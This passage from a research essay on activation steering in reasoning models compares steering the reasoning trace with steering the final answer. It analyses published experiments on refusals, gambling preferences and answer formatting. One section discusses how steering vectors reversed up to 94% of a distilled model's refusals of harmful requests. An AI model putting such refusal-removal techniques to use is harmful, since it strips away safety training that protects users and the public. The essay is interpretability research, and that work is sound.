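To separate the two, an experimenter can run the same prompts four ways: steering neither part, only the trace, only the answer, or both. The table gives made-up probabilities that the model picks the option the vector pushes toward.

| | Steering off during the answer | Steering on during the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steering off during the trace | 20% | 35% |
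| Steering on during the trace | 60% | 80% |

If P(on, off) means that steering is on during the trace and off during the answer, three comparisons follow:

trace effect = P(on, off) − P(off, off) = 60 − 20 = 40 points

answer effect = P(off, on) − P(off, off) = 35 − 20 = 15 points

interaction = P(on, on) − P(on, off) − P(off, on) + P(off, off) = 80 − 60 − 35 + 20 = 5 points

The interaction is what the two kinds of steering achieve together beyond the sum of their separate effects.

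An experiment that steers either every token or none produces only the 20% and 80% figures. Those figures would be the same if steering the answer produced the whole effect and steering the trace did nothing. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered every token, so we can't tell from their flip rates whether the changed reasoning led to the changed tool call. The rationalisations in their traces are consistent with either explanation.

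Statisticians use the term "mediation analysis" for this kind of split. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies it to misleading hints, estimating how much a hint changes the probability of the hinted answer directly and how much it does so through the trace. Hints are easier to study this way than steering vectors because an experimenter can delete a hint from the prompt and have the model reprocess the rest, whereas a steering vector also leaves altered activations at every token where it was applied.

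The two kinds of steering are also hard to match in strength. A trace may run to hundreds of tokens and a multiple-choice answer to one or two, so steering the trace at the same α involves many more edits. If steering the trace has a larger effect at that α, the number of edits might be the only reason.

### Three senses of survival

Retention measures whether a steering effect that shows up when the model is forced to answer early is still there after the model has reasoned for longer. This measure makes little sense for answer steering, because no reasoning follows the answer.

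A steering effect survives switch-off if it continues after the experimenter stops adding the vector. For trace steering, the closer P(on, off) is to P(on, on), the more of the effect survives.

Finally, an effect can survive an opposing trace, meaning that steering changes the choice even though the text already written favours the unsteered option. The natural test is to compare answer steering after an unsteered trace with the same steering without a trace.

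An effect can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a steered trace ends with "so I'll take the gamble". If the experimenter switches the vector off at that point, the model will probably still take the gamble, because it only has to repeat its choice. If the experimenter had switched the vector off halfway through the trace, the model might have worked out the expected values and taken the certain sum.

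### Where one model carries a refusal

The closest published experiment is in *Beyond a Single Direction*, where Yang and colleagues studied refusals in the 8B Llama distill of R1. They tested 100 harmful requests that the model always refuses without steering, and used a vector built from its activations on harmful and harmless requests. Refusals are convenient because the unsteered choice is clear, so the results can show where the model carries the decision.

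| Trace from which the model answers | Steering | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Off | 0% |
| Original | On | 39% |
| None | On | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | On | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | Off | 48% |

The most direct comparison is between the 48% for the rewritten trace without steering and the 39% for steering with the original trace. With 100 requests in each arrangement, this 9-point gap has a 95% interval of roughly −5 to 23 points if we treat the samples as independent. A second vector, taken from the end of the trace instead of the end of the request, raised the 39% to 43%. These figures alone don't establish that steering the reasoning lasts better.

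Yang and colleagues found that the two together reversed 94% of refusals. If the two effects were independent, a refusal would withstand both with probability 0.61 × 0.52, or about 0.32, so the combination would reverse only about 68%.

The 68% expected under independence is, if anything, too high, because some requests are probably closer to the borderline than others and would tend to flip in both arrangements. At the opposite extreme, no request flips in both, and the expected total is 39 + 48 = 87%. Even then, 7 requests in 100 must have flipped only when the steering and the rewritten trace acted together.

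Those 7 requests are within measurement error. The automatic classifier used to identify refusals agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 test cases. The 26-point gap between 68% and 94% is harder to attribute to that error. The results are consistent with Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the activations and the trace jointly maintain the refusal.

Steering reversed 70% of refusals when the model had no reasoning trace and 39% when it had its original one, so the original trace seems to have cancelled 31 of the 70 points, or 44% of the effect. However, the published results don't include a run with neither steering nor a trace. If removing the trace alone made the model comply with 20% of the requests, steering would have added only 50 points, and the original trace would have cancelled 11 of them.

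The steering effect fell by about half, from 94% to 48%, when the model answered from the steered trace with steering switched off. Similarly, the hinted traces described earlier kept influencing the answer after the experimenters removed the hint.

The other half is effectively a reversion. On at least 46 requests, the model must have switched from compliance back to refusal when the steering stopped, even though it still had the trace written under steering. Its reasoning was already finished, so it didn't write "wait" or visibly reconsider. It seems to have decided to refuse again based on the request itself. Looking for reversions only in the trace would have missed all of these cases.

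This result covers only one model and one behaviour. Companies train models specifically to refuse, so an ordinary preference might not come back as readily. The rates also vary with the layer, and 39% is the highest that Yang and colleagues found. They used greedy decoding, so a request that the steered model would answer 51% of the time counts the same as one it would answer 99% of the time.

### Why keeping the trace doesn't isolate the answer

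Yang and colleagues' setups don't quite match the four versions of the ideal experiment. They added the vector at all token positions, so even when they kept the original trace, the model's internal representation of it changed.

This can alter how much weight the model gives a sentence. Zhao and colleagues steered the activations of single reasoning steps without changing the text, and could make a model use or disregard a step. Some of the 39% may therefore come from the model giving less weight to the arguments for refusing. Steering that began with the first token of the answer would leave that weight unchanged and might well reverse fewer refusals.

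The 48% figure has the opposite problem, because the model received the steered trace as plain text, without the vector, and computed new activations for it. In ordinary trace steering, the altered activations stay in the model's cache after the experimenter switches the vector off, so trace steering could reverse more than 48% of refusals. Consistent with this, *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) reports that intervening only on trace activations is enough to control the same model's final output.

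If both guesses are right, trace steering's advantage is larger than the gap between 48% and 39%. Nobody has run the two missing versions on these requests.

What the experiment does compare is text with activations. That makes three possible routes from a vector to a choice, namely the words of the trace, the stored activations behind those words, and the push on the answer itself. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) shows how to isolate the stored activations. In its design, a model chooses between two zones, each described in earlier turns. The descriptions come from unsteered runs and are equally pleasant on average. The experimenters then have the model process the same text twice, once with a vector added at the tokens about one zone and once without, and leave the final question unsteered in both. The measure is

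Δm = m(steered cache) − m(unsteered cache)

where m is the model's margin in favour of one option. The words are identical in the two runs and the answer isn't steered, so an average difference can come only from the stored activations. The same method would work on a reasoning trace.

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, added a vector to Qwen3-1.7B only at paragraph breaks inside the trace and found that the edited activations left in the cache barely changed later tokens. This may not hold when steering every token of a trace, which leaves many more edited activations in the cache.

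### How the answer draws on the trace

Steering the reasoning trace can still affect the answer after the steering vector is removed only if the answer depends on the trace. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined this dependence in three models distilled from R1 in *From Reasoning to Answer*. They first found that answer tokens attended substantially to the trace and relatively little to the question, though the questions were short mathematics problems and much further from the answer.

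As the model wrote its answer, the attention of some heads in the middle layers moved through the reasoning trace from the start toward the end, often stopping near a "wait" or an "alternatively". In several cases the attention followed parallel paths, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as the model drawing on more than one attempt at the solution. If that is right, when a trace first supports the steered option and then returns to the unsteered one, the model may use both lines of reasoning in its answer.

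Zhang and colleagues also intervened on the model to test whether its answer depends on what it attends to, since attention weights alone don't prove this. They made pairs of questions that differed in one detail. For example, one question asked whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides, and the other asked the same about a hexagon. They then copied the activation of the decisive word from one trace into the other. This moved the model's preference by up to about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the answer flips completely.

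A single position in the trace can thus have a large effect on the answer. The effect was stronger when the trace had already stated its result in the same "boxed" notation as the final answer, probably because the model could copy the pattern. Trace steering may therefore last best when the trace states its choice in the same words as the answer. This is often the case when the model chooses between two named options, but usually not when it refuses, since it then has to compose a new response.

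Copying the activation had less effect in later layers, and changes at the final answer tokens began to have an effect at about the same depth. Information therefore seems to move from the trace to the answer in the middle layers. Steering the trace above those layers could still change its words, but would have less effect on the answer through the stored activations.

The answer doesn't always follow the trace, even without steering. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, tracked where in the trace each answer token's attention was centred:

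yᵢ = Σⱼ tⱼ pᵢⱼ

Here tⱼ is the position of trace token j on a scale from 0 to 1, and pᵢⱼ is the share of answer token i's attention that goes to token j. In correct solutions, y usually rose steadily as the answer progressed, while attention kept returning to key steps such as the plan and the conclusion.

Three annotators looked for this pattern in 200 randomly chosen solutions from the 8B Llama distill. They found it in 159 of 171 correct solutions and in 3 of 26 incorrect ones, and disagreed about the remaining three solutions. The pattern may not cause the correct answers, since an easy problem could produce both an orderly trace and a right answer.

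In one of their failures, the trace reached the right result but was long, cluttered and full of "waits". The model's attention was scattered across it, and the final answer was wrong. Similarly, if a steered model wavers for a long time before returning to its unsteered choice, its final answer may not match that choice. Researchers should therefore score the final answer even when the trace has clearly returned to the unsteered choice.

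Chen and colleagues also built separate steering vectors for the reasoning trace and the answer, which are most of what the four-part experiment needs. In their main results, they applied both vectors together and raised accuracy on school mathematics by up to 2.6 points, so we can't attribute the gain to either stage.

### Steering only while the model thinks

Tak and colleagues come closest to testing this directly with preferences. In an appendix, they repeated some of their gambling tasks on Qwen3-4B, applying the vector only during the trace instead of during both the trace and the answer. They used a strength of 40, the top of the range they recommend for this model.

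Tak and colleagues found that steering only the reasoning shifted the model's choices in broadly the same way as steering both the reasoning and the answer. They compared how often the model gambled, how it valued larger sums, how it weighted probabilities and how it balanced gains against losses. Leaving the answer unsteered changed some details but didn't reliably weaken the effect, so they suggest that much of the steering vector's influence on choices comes from its effect on the reasoning.

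This is good evidence that the effects of emotional steering can last after the vector is removed. It doesn't show that answer steering is weak, because they didn't test steering the answer alone. Suppose that steering throughout, steering only the trace and steering only the answer all raised cautious choices from 10% to 60%. Removing the vector from the answer would then make no difference, as they found, even though answer steering had as large an effect as trace steering. The comparison is also shown only as fitted curves for one model at one strength, so it's hard to tell how close the "broadly similar" results are.

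In the refusal experiment, by contrast, removing the steering from the answer halved the effect. The difference could come from the stored activations, which Yang and colleagues recomputed from plain text, while Tak and colleagues just confined the vector to the trace. The kind of answer could also matter. Qwen3-4B had to give one of two options, and its trace had usually settled on one already, whereas the distill had to write a whole response to a request it had been strongly trained to refuse.

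Rerunning the gambling tasks from the text of the steered traces alone would help decide between these explanations. If the effect fell by half, the stored activations would account for much of it. If it stayed the same, the text would be enough to produce it, and the difference from the refusal experiment would more likely come from the decision or the model.

### Steering that stops before the reasoning does

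Turning off steering at the end of the reasoning trace is an easy test of whether its effect lasts, because the model has already finished reasoning. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, stopped much earlier, steering only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four positions. They tested two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models on safety, sentiment, politeness and the format of answers to mathematics problems.

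These brief edits often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to the models' general abilities. On the formatting tasks, the steered behaviour appeared only in the final answer, after the reasoning. One of these tasks required the answer in plain text, although the models usually seem to put mathematical answers in a box. Steering produced plain-text answers more reliably than an instruction in the prompt did.

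The formatting effect therefore persisted after steering stopped and the model reasoned further. But nothing in a mathematics solution gives the model a reason to reconsider its answer format. Steering toward a gamble is a much harder test of persistence, because the model may calculate the gamble's value as it reasons.

Zhu and Zhu partly explain how editing one token can have such a lasting effect. Later tokens keep attending to it, as they would to an instruction in the prompt. Changing its vector alters both how much attention it receives and what information it passes on. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, editing an existing token can give an attention head exactly the same output as adding a new token to the prompt. The proof covers one head in one layer and holds the rest of the context fixed, so it doesn't establish that the whole model would behave the same way.

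They also work out how strong a single edit must be to stand in for many weaker ones:

β = λ × (attention to all the steered tokens) / (attention to the single token)

Here λ is the strength of the repeated edits and β is the strength of the single edit. If a head gives 40% of its attention to the steered tokens together and 5% to the last prompt token, a single edit at that token has to be eight times as strong as the repeated edits. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, this formula gave the closest match among the strengths tried. But matching an attention head's output doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, because repeated edits also change the tokens that follow.

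Zhu and Zhu can't tell whether the altered activations or the generated text makes the effect last. In their refusal example, steering a single token led the model to open with "Sorry", and that word alone could account for the rest of the response. Recomputing the activations from the text once the model has generated the first few tokens would distinguish the two explanations.

Trace steering can also change the reasoning a lot and the answer very little. Vitenko built a vector to discourage doubt and added it again at each paragraph break, and its effect hadn't faded by the fiftieth paragraph. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, it shortened the output by 45.8% but lowered accuracy by only 0.82 percentage points, so most of the reasoning it removed evidently wasn't needed for the answer. Accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points on competition problems, where more of the checking was probably useful.

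Written reasoning can also counteract an intervention that disrupts a model's direct answers. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) studies Gemma-4-26B, a model that processes images and text, on a task that requires matching pictures by the relations between objects. Disabling three attention heads reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance. When the same model reasoned in writing first, with those heads still disabled, it was right 100% of the time, apparently because the reasoning reached the answer without them.

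This result shows why a vector that changes direct answers may fail once the model is allowed to reason. If the vector affects only the direct route to an answer, the model can still reach its original answer through the reasoning trace. The reasoning may preserve the steered choice instead if the vector also changes what the model writes in the trace, as the fear vector did in Qwen3-8B. The comparison is limited because the experiment disabled heads rather than adding a vector, and its task has a right answer that the model can work out.
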